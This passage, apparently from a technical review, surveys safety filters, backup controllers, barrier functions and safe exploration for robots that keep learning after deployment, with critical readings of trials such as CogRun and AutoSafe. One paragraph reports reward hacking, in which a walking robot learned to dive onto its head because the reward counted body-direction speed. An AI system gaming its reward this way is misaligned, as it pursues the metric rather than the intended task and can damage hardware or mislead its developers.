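A different approach allows the learned policy to be bad and limits when it may act. Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex design, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can analyse completely. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, give the switching rule that most such filters share:

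action = learned policy's action, if the safety margin exceeds a minimum

action = backup controller's action, otherwise

A situation is recoverable if the backup controller can keep the robot safe from then on. The monitor allows a learned action only if every situation it could lead to before the next check is recoverable. A robot that starts in a recoverable situation therefore always stays in one. The wall filter works this way, with full braking as its backup, but its switching distance of 0.56 metres doesn't include how far the robot moves between checks. At 1.5 m/s and 20 checks a second, that adds 7.5 centimetres, so the filter should switch at about 0.64 metres.

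This proof assumes nothing about the learned policy, so it still holds if the robot changes that policy every day. CogRun's fixed backup controller follows the same pattern. The proof does assume that the monitor measures the margin correctly and on time. It also assumes that the backup controller works from every situation the monitor classifies as recoverable, which is not true on the wet floor.

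In the original design, once the backup controller takes over, it keeps control. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), Phan and colleagues added a rule for handing control back and retrained the neural controller after each takeover. Zhou and colleagues recommend logging both the actions the policy proposed and the actions the robot took, because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy.

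A backup controller can also stop the robot from doing its job. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated quadcopter whose goal lay behind an obstacle and whose backup manoeuvre was to hover. The quadcopter stayed safe but got stuck, because no path to the goal kept hovering available as a backup the whole way.

Hard switching interferes with learning too. When the filter steps in, the executed action no longer depends on what the policy proposed. Ten different dangerous proposals then lead to the same braking and the same reward, so the critic can't learn which was worst, and the policy gets little information about how to avoid the next takeover. Cao and colleagues replace the switch with a blend:

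action = (1 − w) × learned action + w × backup action

The weight *w* rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows, which reduces exploration because its variance is multiplied by (1 − w)². The method uses the smallest *w* that keeps the probability of an unsafe margin below a chosen level. If the learned action leaves an average margin of 5 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and the backup action leaves 30 centimetres, *w* has to be about 0.26 to keep the risk below one in a thousand.

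Cao and colleagues report that the blend was about as safe as standard filters in simulation, and they also trained it on a physical cart that balances a pole. But the formula for *w* assumes that the margin changes linearly between the two actions. If the learned action steers the robot to the left of a pillar and the backup action steers it to the right, a blend could steer it into the pillar. The method allows a hard switch for such cases.

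### Barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the switch gradual in a different way, by limiting how fast the robot may use up its safety margin. The designers define a number *h* for every situation, positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. For the wall, a suitable choice is

h = distance to the wall − speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

This is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. The filter then requires

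rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. When *h* is large it may fall quickly, and when *h* is zero it may not fall at all. At each step the filter takes the policy's proposed action and finds the closest action that meets this condition. Tonkens and colleagues say that for typical robots a computer can solve this problem more than 100 times a second.

With α at 3 per second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s on dry rock may hold its speed but not accelerate when the wall is 1.06 metres away. At 0.81 metres it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 0.56 metres it must brake fully.

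*h* is guaranteed never to drop below zero, provided that in every situation inside the safe region the motors can produce an action that meets the condition. In the wall example, full braking always meets it. Finding a valid *h* is difficult for a robot with many joints. A method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute one by assuming that disturbances always push in the worst possible direction within stated bounds. It computes *h* on a grid of situations. With 100 points per dimension, a four-dimensional grid has 100 million points and a six-dimensional grid has a trillion. According to Tonkens and colleagues, the method is usually limited to fewer than six dimensions.

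Two barrier functions that are each valid alone may not be valid together. In simulation, Tonkens and colleagues gave a wheeled robot a separate function for each of two obstacles and enforced both. The combined safe region wrongly included positions between the obstacles where no action satisfied both conditions, and the robot collided.

On the wet floor, a filter still set for braking at 2 m/s² lets *h* fall below zero even with the brakes fully on. The robot hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s, slower than with the last-moment filter because it started braking about a metre away. If the designers had built the filter for any braking between 1 and 2 m/s², the guarantee would have covered both floors.

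### Planning an escape at every step

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for *h*. Instead, it looks for an escape plan before each action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) developed the approach in *A Predictive Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control of Constrained Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. At each step the filter solves this problem:

choose actions u₀, u₁, …, to make u₀ as close as possible to the policy's proposal

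subject to: each predicted situation follows from the last according to the model, every one respects the limits, and the final one lies in a set known to be safe

The robot carries out only u₀, then plans again. For the robot approaching the wall, the known safe set could be all states in which the robot is standing still, at any distance from the wall. The filter accepts the policy's next action if the robot could take it and then still stop in time. At 20 steps a second, stopping from 1.5 m/s takes 15 steps on dry rock and 30 on the wet floor, so the plan has to cover at least that many steps.

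If the filter has a complete plan now, it will also have one at the next step, because it can drop the action just taken, keep the rest of the plan, and add a step from a simple controller that keeps the robot in the safe set. If the computer fails to find a new plan in time, the robot can continue with the old one. This property, called recursive feasibility, means one complete plan at the start guarantees safety for as long as the assumptions hold.

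The argument holds only if the predictions match what the robot does, or miss by no more than the error the plan allows for, and if the final set is safe. Standing still is a reasonable final set for a wheeled robot, but a four-legged robot that freezes mid-stride on loose rock may fall over. The filter also has to solve a planning problem at every step on the same computer that runs and trains the policy.

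### Correcting a filter during operation

If a filter fails because its model is out of date, the robot could update the filter as well as the policy. Tonkens and colleagues do this for barrier functions. They start from an existing *h*, which may be slightly wrong, and repeatedly apply

new h = the smaller of (current distance to failure) and (h + time step × best guaranteed rate of change of h)

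The last term is the best rate the robot can achieve against the worst disturbance within the bounds. The update lowers *h* wherever even the best action would let the margin fall. On the wet floor, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s and 0.8 metres from the wall would have a positive *h* under the old braking figure. With the new figure, repeated updates would push *h* below zero for that situation, and the filter would class it as unsafe.

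A more cautious version only shrinks the safe region until it is valid again, and then lets it grow. Tonkens and colleagues prove that no iteration of this version increases the number of unsafe situations labelled safe. They also note that when conditions suddenly get worse, the robot may already be in a wrongly labelled situation, where nothing guarantees its safety. For example, a robot 0.8 metres from the wall when the filter learns about the wet floor will crash, although more gently than if the filter had never learned about it.

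The team tested the method on physical robots, comparing it with the same filter cut off from news of the change.

| Test | With updates | Without updates |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter meets an obstacle hidden behind another | 10 of 10 safe | 0 of 10 |
| Quadcopter flies through a fan's wind in a narrow gap | 9 of 10 safe | 0 of 10 |

In a third test, a block fell across a wheeled robot's path. Over five trials, the updating filter consistently found another route, while the other filter drove the robot into the block. The comparison mostly shows that a filter needs new information, since one that assumes an empty path could hardly have avoided the block.

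None of these robots was self-contained. A desktop computer with a high-end graphics card did the calculations, a motion-capture system tracked the robots, and the team simulated the sensors that detected obstacles and wind. The team had also measured the fan's wind at several speeds beforehand, so the filter already had bounds for the disturbance and only had to recognise it. The models had at most four dimensions.

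The filter needed up to two seconds to settle after the hidden obstacle appeared. A robot walking at 1.5 m/s covers three metres in two seconds. A lighter version of the method recalculates only the points near the edge of the safe region and doesn't need a graphics chip. In simulation, it kept a wheeled robot safe in nine of ten runs. The other run ended in a collision, possibly because new values of *h* reached the filter late.

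To use such a method, the mine robot would have to measure its grip before it needed to brake hard. It could brake briefly every few metres and compare the result with its model. Zhou and colleagues add that after any change to the policy, monitor or backup controller, developers should check all three together, because a new policy may take the robot into situations where the old monitor has never been used.

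### Trying only settings that are probably safe

When a robot learns by adjusting a few settings, such as step height, theory can restrict which settings it tries. The standard method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains how SafeOpt works and criticises how people use it.

The designers supply at least one safe setting and a threshold that a measured score must not fall below. After each trial, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every setting an estimated score μ and an uncertainty σ. The uncertainty is small near settings the robot has tried and larger further away. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x that is already in the safe set satisfies

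μ(x) − β × σ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ threshold

The first two terms form the lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of the score at x. L is the most the score can change per unit change in the setting. If the threshold is 0.2, the lower bound at a step height of 6 centimetres is 0.5, and L is 0.1 per centimetre, the robot may try any height from 3 to 9 centimetres. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt tries the one whose score is most uncertain.

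Designers choose a probability in advance. With that probability, no trial in the run falls below the safety threshold, and the search approaches the best setting it can reach through safe ones. It will not find a better setting if reaching it requires testing unsafe ones along the way.

The proof depends on β, which has to be large enough for the confidence bounds to hold everywhere at once. The usual formula is

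β = B + R × √(2 × (information gain + 1 + log(1/δ)))

where R describes the measurement noise, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and information gain measures how much the trials could reveal. B is an upper limit on the norm of the true score function, a single number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. No sensor measures this norm. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too low a value of B may lead to unsafe trials, while too high a value makes the search overcautious. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) concludes that, because B is so hard to set, SafeOpt with any fixed B has no formal safety guarantee in practice.

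Developers have mostly avoided the problem by setting β to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of used such a shortcut, which means the proof no longer applies. They ran SafeOpt with β at 2 on a simulated function 10,000 times, and 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial. That rate is for one function, and in a related test the error rate varied greatly between functions. Other teams have reported successful trials on real robots with these shortcuts. But if a robot must not fail even once, there is no chance to discover that its β is too small.

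Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, LoSBO, that bases safety only on L, measured scores and a limit on measurement noise. L is easier for an engineer to reason about than B because it is a rate of change. L still has to come from prior knowledge, since estimating it from trials would require those trials to be safe already.

A follow-up paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), argues that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type methods in practice while they depend on a numerical value for B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) addresses this by deliberately overestimating the norm from data, and includes a safety proof for the algorithm. This is progress, but the first few trials still have to be safe when there is little data for the estimate.

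All these methods suit a robot with a few settings much better than one that changes a whole neural network. The original SafeOpt searches a grid of possible settings, and five settings with 100 values each already give ten billion combinations. SafeOpt also assumes that the score function stays fixed. As the mine robot's knee wears, a step height that was safe in March may make the robot fall in June, but the model still gives the March result full weight.

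### When adaptation causes the instability

Control engineers faced a similar problem decades before neural networks became common in robots. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts, while the machine is running. The X-15 rocket plane had one in the 1960s. By around 1980, researchers had proved that several such designs were stable, but the proofs covered only machines that matched the assumed equations.

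Suppose a motor's speed y responds to a command u according to

rate of change of y = −y + 2u

The designers want it to follow a smoother reference speed, and they let the controller set u = k × (target) − θ × y. The right values are k = 1.5 and θ = 1, but the controller doesn't have them. It measures the error e between the actual and reference speeds, then changes θ at a rate of g × e × y and k at a rate of −g × e × (target), where g is the learning rate. To prove stability, add up the squared errors:

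V = e²/2 + (1/g) × [(error in θ)² + (error in k)²]

If the motor obeys the assumed equation, the rate of change of V is −3e². V can therefore never grow, so the speed error and the gains stay bounded.

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues simulated this example with a motor that also had a fast internal response, which died out in a fraction of a second. Designers normally leave this kind of response out of a model. The motor is stable for any positive θ under the assumed equation, but with the fast response included it becomes unstable when θ exceeds about 17, because at around 2.6 cycles per second the delays add up until each correction pushes the wrong way.

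The adaptation could reach a gain of 17 by itself, even though the correct value is 1. If a small, steady ripple disturbs the measured speed, it appears in both e and y. Their product then contains the ripple squared, which is never negative, so θ keeps rising slowly. The motor may run well for a long time before θ crosses the limit and the speed starts to swing out of control. Rohrs and colleagues also triggered the instability with a target that oscillated at the critical frequency.

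Engineers responded by capping the gains, pausing adaptation when the error is small, or slowly pulling the gains towards their starting values. Each fix requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out. The mine robot's joints flex and its motor electronics add delays, so the same caution applies to any gains it adjusts on its own. The robot could walk well for a week while its gains were still drifting.

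### How small risks add up

Even a valid guarantee usually leaves a small probability of failure, and a robot that updates itself every day takes that risk every day. Zhou and colleagues describe the total with the union bound, a basic rule of probability:

probability of at least one violation ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here p₁ is an upper limit on the risk for the first update, p₂ for the second, and so on. If each daily update carries a risk of at most 0.001, the limit for a year is 365 × 0.001 = 0.365. The rule holds even when one failure makes another more likely. If failures were independent and each day's risk were exactly 0.001, the probability of at least one failure in a year would be lower, about 0.31. After 1,000 days the limit reaches 1, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

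To keep the yearly risk at 1%, the designers would have to limit the daily risk to about one in 36,500. They could also limit the total risk over the robot's whole life and give each update a smaller share than the last. If the lifetime limit is 1% and the shares shrink in inverse proportion to the square of the day number, the risk allowed on day 365 is about one in 22 million.

The update gate can also make errors, because a bad policy may pass by luck. If each bad policy has a 5% chance of passing the test strip and the robot tries 20 of them independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this risk from physical harm, which can also happen during rejected trials, recoveries and resets. They also warn that reusing the same test feedback to choose updates makes the test less trustworthy. An update can also make the robot forget safe behaviour.

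The yearly figure of 0.365 holds only if each daily limit still holds as the robot changes. Testing can hardly establish this, because showing with 95% confidence that one policy's daily risk is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 days without a violation, all with that same policy. The daily limit therefore has to come mostly from a model, which includes figures such as the braking rate of 2 m/s². If water has covered the floor since that rate was measured, the risk for that day may be far above 0.001, and the yearly limit no longer holds.

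## Trials of robots that learn to walk and navigate

Researchers have to let a robot practise on a real floor to find out whether it will learn anything useful, because a safety proof doesn't show that. Legged robots can now learn to walk in minutes this way, but the early ones relied on a separate computer and on people to pick them up.

### Walking in hours, then in minutes

In 2018 Haarnoja and colleagues reported that a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, had learned to walk forwards in about two hours. A person had to step in hundreds of times, because the robot kept falling over or walking out of its training area.

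In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a Minitaur robot to walk while keeping it inside a 5-by-2-metre area and limiting its falls. The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in the same session. Before each attempt, a short program chose the direction that led towards the centre of the area. This worked because even a poor policy usually moved the robot slightly in the chosen direction. To limit falls, the team set a maximum tilt of 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways, and used a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the penalty for exceeding these limits. When the robot did fall, a hand-written program stood it up again, which took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole attempt at walking.

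On flat ground the robot learned to walk in both directions in an hour and a half. Two of three runs needed no human help, and in the third someone freed the robot from a corner twice. Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on a rubber doormat with crevices. These surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets, mainly because the training areas were smaller. Ha and colleagues counted falls only in simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times per training run with the tilt limit and more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty with the best possible weight reduced falls further, but finding that weight takes many training runs.

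A workstation, rather than the Minitaur itself, chose the robot's actions 50 times a second and trained the networks. Cables for power, communication and motion capture hung from a swinging rod so that the robot wouldn't get tangled in them.

Two years later, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) cut the learning time to 20 minutes in *A Walk in the Park*. They trained a four-legged Unitree A1 on foam tiles, a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. The robot started from scratch on each surface and learned to cross it in about 20,000 steps. The team repeated the foam tile trial four times, and the robot learned to cross the tiles each time.

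The speed came largely from reusing data. In the twentieth of a second between two actions, the computer updated the critic 20 times. Updating a critic this often on little data tends to make it overestimate rewards, so the team used standard methods to limit the network's values. They also had to rewrite their software, because the first version was too slow for the laptop they took outdoors. That version made 700 critic updates a second on a workstation, and the final version made 2,400. The task needed only 400, so a computer small enough for a robot to carry might have been fast enough, but in these trials the training ran on the laptop and its graphics card.

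People still helped by lifting the robot when it reached the edge of the training area. The reward dropped to zero whenever no foot touched the ground, so the robot earned no reward while being carried. A policy from an earlier project stood it up after falls, which Smith and colleagues don't count. The designers had also restricted how far each joint could move, and without that restriction a simulated robot made no progress.

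An early version of the reward function rewarded the robot for speed in the direction its body was pointing. The robot learned to dive onto its head, because its body pointed at the ground during a dive, so falling counted as moving forwards. The team fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead. Such reward hacking lasts minutes when people are watching, but an isolated robot could keep diving until it broke something.

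In the outdoor trials, the robot learned to walk even though the speed estimate from its joints and motion sensors was consistently too low compared with an external tracking system. A biased measurement can be good enough for learning if faster walking still scores higher.

For comparison, Smith and colleagues cite a controller that needed 1.2 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about four and a half months of walking. That controller could walk on many kinds of terrain, while the 20-minute trials show only that the robot could learn to walk on each surface separately. The mine robot crosses wet rock, gravel and steel on one trip, so it would need to learn to walk on all three without forgetting any.

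DayDreamer, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a different method to reduce the data a robot needs. The robot learns a world model and generates extra practice from it. In Smith and colleagues' comparison of published results, an A1 trained this way learned to walk indoors in an hour and 72,000 steps, without resets. The comparison omits the robot's falls and the computer used to train it. For a robot on its own, learning without resets matters far more than learning 40 minutes faster.

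### A cheaper gait without a fall

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged A1 robot to walk efficiently by rewarding it for using less energy. The policy adjusted how often the robot stepped, how much of each stride a foot spent in the air, and how the legs were timed, while a conventional controller calculated the motor torques.

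After 45 minutes of real data, the robot had learned to step less often and used 34% less energy than with its nominal trot. It never fell, and nobody had to reset it by hand. The 45 minutes exclude battery changes and the time the robot spent repositioning itself. The comparison is with the nominal trot, not a gait tuned to save energy, so an engineer might have found part of the saving by lowering the step frequency manually.

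A recovery controller prevented falls by taking over early, when the body's height left the range from 20 to 30 centimetres, its tilt passed 15 degrees, or it moved sideways or rolled too fast. The team counted a fall only when the body dropped below 10 centimetres, so the robot had room to recover. They also tried a learned recovery policy, but a conventional controller that they had tuned in simulation worked better on the real robot. They set the limits that triggered recovery by running random actions on the real A1 and adjusting them until it stopped falling. The designers of an isolated robot could do the same before delivery, though they would be testing on their own floor rather than the mine's.

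The policy lost one point of reward for each step the recovery controller was in control. In the energy task, the recovery controller's share of steps fell from 20% to almost zero. Hard switching can deprive a policy of useful feedback, but this policy had only a few gait settings to adjust and evidently still learned.

Using the same method, the robot spent 29 minutes learning to walk with its feet close together and did not fall. Balancing on two legs was much harder. The team first trained the balancing policy in simulation, and the robot then fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of real practice. By the end, the recovery controller was still in charge about two thirds of the time.

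In a simulated version of the narrow gait, Yang and colleagues also halved the sideways speed and roll rate that triggered a takeover. The average number of falls dropped from 335 to 275, a small change compared with the variation between runs, while the reward fell by more than half. Predicting further ahead before handing control back worked much better, cutting falls from 551 to 204 while the reward fell by only about 5%. But such predictions took too much computing for the physical trials, so there the recovery controller kept control for a second each time. In their account of those trials, Yang and colleagues don't say which computer did the training.

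### Learning on the robot's own computer

CogRun, from August 2026, learned on the robot itself, whereas earlier systems of this type depended on a link to remote computers, according to Cai and colleagues. The 15 kg robot with three gaits draws 100 watts at its most energy-efficient speed, so CogRun's 30-watt computer would add 30% to the energy it uses on each trip at that speed.

The backup controller runs 200 times a second on its own chip, so a slow training update shouldn't delay an emergency stop. But that chip is on the same board as the learner's, so a power failure would disable both.

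The backup takes over whenever the robot comes within 1.2 metres of an obstacle or its body moves more than 15 centimetres from its normal height. The paper calls the states within these limits the safety set. Control returns to the learner as soon as the robot is back inside the set. For navigation, the backup is a route planner that produces collision-free paths.

Keeping the backup's experience in a buffer of its own stops the rare moments of danger from disappearing among hours of ordinary walking. Within each of its two buffers, CogRun doesn't pick records at random, as most systems do, but takes those with the highest score:

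score = similarity to the present moment + log(sum of age^−λ over all records in the same group)

Similarity is 1 for an identical record and approaches 0 for a very different one. The second term is higher for groups of records that are large or recent, and λ sets how fast old records lose influence. The idea comes from models of human memory, in which people most easily recall what is familiar, recent and relevant.

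The formula can undervalue a single relevant record. If λ is 0.5, a group of 10,000 consecutive recent records gets about 5.3 from the second term, while a single record from 100 steps ago gets −2.3. Similarity can add at most 1, so the single record ranks lower even if it matches the present moment exactly. In the mine, one earlier slip on a steel plate could rank below thousands of uneventful steps, unless the backup was in control at the time and the record went into the other buffer. Cai and colleagues list better ranking methods as future work.

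The ranking still did better than random selection in simulation, over five runs of 60 trips each. That test used a wheeled vehicle and a high-end desktop computer.

### What the reward asks for

The reward for the navigation task adds up five terms at every step.

| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Body stability | −(weighted squared deviation from the desired body state) | 0.5 |
| Path safety | −1 ÷ distance to the nearest obstacle | 0.05 |
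| Reaching the goal | −(distance to the goal)² | 0.02 |
| Backup in charge | −1 while the backup is active, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| Speed | −(a ÷ forward speed + b × sideways speed²) | 0.002 |

The constants a and b are further weights, and a tiny number added to each divisor prevents division by zero.

The weights alone are misleading about which term matters most, because the goal term has a small weight but squares the distance. At the start of a 30-metre route, assuming distances are in metres, the goal term subtracts 18 points per step, while the penalty for having the backup in charge subtracts half a point.

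Suppose a risky shortcut puts the robot half a metre ahead for one second but also triggers the backup for one second. Using the backup loses the robot 10 points at any distance from the goal. Being half a metre ahead gains it about 12 points at 30 metres from the goal but only about 4 at 10 metres, so the shortcut improves its score only at the longer distance. The reward therefore encourages the robot to take more risks at the beginning of a trip, probably unintentionally. The fixed switch matters more for safety than this penalty does.

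The reward doesn't include energy use. The speed term rewards moving fast and the stability term discourages lurching, but a policy that drained the battery twice as fast would lose no reward directly. The speed term also uses only the magnitude of the forward speed, so it scores walking backwards as highly as walking forwards, and only the other terms discourage walking backwards.

With this reward, the robot's navigation improved within tens of trips. It reached the goal sooner and moved more smoothly than the backup planner did on its own. The robot was learning where to steer and how fast to go, since a separate controller already handled the walking.

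### Twenty trips through the forest

In a second task, the learner commanded six accelerations of the body, three linear and three rotational, instead of three speeds. The reward gained a sixth term, with a weight of 0.0002, that penalised abrupt changes between actions. The backup gained a controller to keep the body stable.

Cai and colleagues compared CogRun with three other systems on a forest path of rounded stones and packed dirt. Two of them, Real-DRL and the Runtime Learning Machine (both from 2025), also pair a learner with a trusted backup. The third, model predictive shielding, allows a learned action only if a prediction shows that a backup could still recover afterwards. Each system learned over 20 consecutive trips.

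| System | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

(The paper prints the last figure as 118 out of 20, but the nine failures imply 11.) A dead zone is a place the robot can reach but can't handle.

The policy carried over from one trip to the next, so the trips weren't independent, and one bad early update could have spoiled several in a row. Luck could therefore produce a gap as large as 19 against 10 more often than the roughly three times in a thousand expected for independent trips. Each system also appears to have had only one learning run, so the result may depend heavily on how that run began.

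Cai and Mao, two of CogRun's three developers, also helped develop Real-DRL and the Runtime Learning Machine, and they ran the comparison themselves. They presumably knew how to set up their earlier systems well, but nobody independent has checked whether they tuned each system equally carefully.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of CogRun caused the improvement. Its stabilising controller comes from Real-DRL, which lost its balance seven times, so that controller alone can't explain why CogRun never did. The improvement may come from the route planner, the choice of training records or the blending of remembered actions. The only test that removed these learning components one by one used the simulated vehicle, which had three wheels and was much less likely to fall over.

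Twenty trips without a fall are also weak evidence of how the robot would perform over a year of service. A robot that fell on one trip in seven would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 trips without falling. In another test, the robot learned for five trips on the stony path and then continued on leaf litter and cobblestones without starting again. Cai and colleagues describe its behaviour there as consistently safe, but they don't report taking it back to the stony path to check whether it could still cross it.

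They also don't explain how the robot got back to the start after each trip. The mine robot has to walk back to its dock by itself, so the trial may not have covered half of its work.

### When the switch comes too late

CogRun's backup takes over only after the robot has left the safety set, so the robot is safe only if the set lies far enough inside the true limits for the backup to work.

A distance of 1.2 metres is reasonable for obstacles but leaves little margin. On the wet floor, the robot needed 1.13 metres to stop when it walked towards the wall at 1.5 m/s. At 1.6 m/s it would need 1.28 metres and hit the wall. Most of the risk comes from the assumed braking, and the high checking rate helps very little because the robot moves less than a centimetre between checks.

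The height limit is more worrying. Yang and colleagues triggered recovery when the body sank to 20 centimetres, but CogRun does so only at 15. A robot in free fall from its normal height of 30 centimetres would pass that mark about 0.07 seconds before hitting the ground. CogRun also has no limit on tilt. If the robot toppled over its feet with stiff legs, it would lean by at least 60 degrees before its body sank to 15 centimetres, and by then no backup could save it. Legs usually slow a fall, and CogRun's learner relies more on remembered safe actions as it approaches the limits, which may be why the robot stayed upright. Adding a limit on tilt would still be an easy improvement, since the robot already tracks the state of its body.

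The safety set has another gap, because neither of its conditions describes places the robot can't handle, such as the dead zone where CogRun's only failed trip ended. The forest in the navigation task had holes hidden under leaves. A planner can avoid obstacles it detects, but a covered hole may look like solid ground until the robot steps in it.

### Control on board, learning elsewhere

AutoSafe, which Cao and colleagues presented in June 2026, blends learned and backup actions gradually. In its physical trial, a Raspberry Pi ran the policy 50 times a second to balance a pole on a moving cart, while a remote workstation calculated new weights and sent them over periodically. If the link had failed, the Pi could have gone on balancing the pole with its latest policy and its backup, but it would have stopped learning.

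Over three runs the cart stayed safe, improved at its task and depended less and less on the backup. A simulation of the task shows why gradual blending might matter for a robot like CogRun's, which switches abruptly. Cao and colleagues set the learner's target position 10 or 20 centimetres from the backup's. With abrupt switching, the critic's errors grew, and after about 20,000 steps the backup's interventions stopped becoming less frequent. With blending, the learner's share of the control kept growing.

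The advantage of blending over abrupt switching seems to depend on the machine. On a simulated quadcopter, AutoSafe scored 741 with no safety violations, while abrupt switching scored 17.5 and averaged 50 violations. On a simulated four-legged robot, AutoSafe scored 2,015 and abrupt switching scored 1,880, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs, and abrupt switching caused almost no violations. The case for blending on a walking robot is therefore weaker than the quadcopter result suggests. The physical trial used a cart on a track, so it doesn't establish whether blending helps a robot that walks.

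### Storing successes instead of changing weights

A robot can avoid most of the computing that training requires by adding to a memory instead of changing its neural networks. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the company Skylark Labs developed with researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. It is meant for robots with little or no connectivity, such as one in a mine shaft.

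Developers train the system's networks in the laboratory and then freeze them. The system stores its skills as "capsules", each recording what the robot perceived and how it acted. To carry out a task, it finds the capsule that best fits the present scene and adjusts the stored movement to the scene's geometry. If the situation was slightly unfamiliar but the movement still worked, the system saves the attempt as a new capsule. Saving a capsule takes one pass through the network and one write to memory, without the repeated updates that CogRun makes. The memory has a fixed size, so the system merges similar capsules and gradually discards others.

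Singh and colleagues report that saving capsules raised the success rate on varied versions of known tasks from 74.0% to 87.9%. They also found that, in simulation, learning later tasks lowered performance on earlier ones by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra weights.

These results come from a company testing its own system. In the tests on physical robots, the company trained both that system and its competitors on data it had collected. Using the same data makes the comparison fairer, but independent teams would still need to repeat it. The forgetting result comes from simulation, so it doesn't show that a physical robot would retain its skills through months of wear. The paper covers five kinds of machine, including a four-legged robot and a quadcopter, so the 13.9-point gain isn't specifically about walking.

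The method is also narrower than learning by trial and error. It saves only successes close to what the robot can already do. The paper does not cover learning from detected failures or coping with entirely new kinds of task. If the mine robot slipped every time it stepped on a steel plate, it would have no success to save. CogRun's learner could at least use those slips to lower its estimate of the actions that caused them.

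One of the system's frozen networks, a vision-language model, judges whether each skill succeeded. If it classifies a lucky stumble as a good crossing, the robot saves the stumble and may repeat it.

A bad capsule should at least be easier to remove than a bad change to a network's weights, because each update to the network alters many weights at once. Nguyen and colleagues see a wider trend among developers of humanoid robots toward putting changes after delivery into small, reversible modules. But a bad capsule still has to be detected before it can be removed, and in the mine only the robot can do that.

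## Trials of robot arms that practise and update themselves

A walking robot that falls can often stand up and try again on the spot, but a robot arm changes the objects it practises on. Suppose the mine's owner gives the inspection robot an arm so that it can lift the hinged cover of each pump gauge and wipe the glass with a cloth. Once the robot has opened a cover, it can't practise opening it again until something closes it. If it drops the cloth through a floor grating, it can't practise wiping, however its policy is updated.

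Success is also harder for an arm to sense. A walking robot can estimate its speed from its joints and motion sensors, but an arm's joint sensors can't detect whether a glass is clean, so the robot needs a camera and a program that assesses the image.

All this makes practice slow. *RLinf-USER* (Zang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software system for training physical robots. The paper notes that nobody can speed up the real world or reset it easily, and it treats data collection, rather than computing, as the main bottleneck. The system keeps the robots practising while training runs separately, and it saves every attempt to disk so that a crash doesn't erase it. Both ideas would suit a robot in a mine. But the system is mainly for robots that act on site while their training happens in the cloud, an arrangement that is increasingly common for large models.

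### Learning to put things back

In most laboratories, a person resets the scene after each attempt. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the robot learn to do this itself. The method trains one policy to attempt the task and another to return everything to the starting state. The reset policy has its own critic, which predicts how well a reset would go from the current situation. If the prediction drops too low, the robot abandons the attempt and resets while a reset is still possible.

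*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several later projects that built on this idea. Gupta and colleagues (2021) chose tasks so that the end of one was the start of another. MEDAL++ (2023) learned both a task and how to undo it. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot teacher reset the scene, scored the attempts and protected a humanoid learner.

Zhou and colleagues note that learned resets need physical trials of their own and can fail. A critic can hardly learn which situations the robot cannot recover from unless the robot gets into some of them, and in a tunnel the first such situation may end the practice. Fang and colleagues add that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to be learning. For example, a cube wedged against a wall is harder to pick up than one in the middle of a table.

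### Practising whatever the scene allows

FIND, which Fang and colleagues presented in September 2026, mostly avoids resets. A single arm worked at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug stand. The team gave it eight tasks in four pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer, so that each task could undo the other in its pair.

After every attempt, a vision-language model (a model that takes in both pictures and text) looks at the table and works out which of the eight tasks are possible. FIND then picks one of these at random, giving each task a weight:

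weight = 1 − success rate over the last 20 attempts

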